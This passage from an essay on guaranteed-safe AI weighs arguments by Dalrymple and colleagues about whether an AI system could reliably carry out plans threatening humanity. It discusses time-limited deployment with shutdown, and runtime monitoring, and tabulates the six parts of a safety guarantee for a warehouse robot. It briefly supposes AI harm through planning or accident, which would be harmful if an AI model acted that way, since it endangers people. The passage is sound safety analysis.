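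Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because feedback can make a plan reliable without long-range prediction. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather, which people could partly control, but only by adjusting their actions every day. An AI system can also cause harm by accident, without any plan.

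Their remaining argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't strengthen a weak bound. Developers can sometimes respond to a weak bound by promising less. Ammann quotes the original paper's proposal to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

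The same commenter objects that monitoring a system during operation would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model being accurate, and monitoring can provide evidence of when it isn't.

### What the guarantee must state

For the warehouse robot, a complete statement has six parts.

| Part | For the robot | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Property | It stays at least 10 cm from shelves and people | A robot that never moves would also satisfy this, so delivering the goods needs a separate claim |
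| Horizon | 50 steps, or 5 seconds | An hour contains 720 such segments, and their added risks exceed 100% |
| Policy | The controller as frozen before the 1,500 test runs | An updated controller may take routes that the test didn't cover |
| Start states | The distribution used by both the verifier and the test | A robot that is already moving may be outside it |
| Error bound | At most 0.2% of runs leave their tubes, which brings the total risk to at most 0.4% | Without it, the verifier's result applies only to the model |
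| Confidence | 95% | A worse system could have passed the same test by luck |
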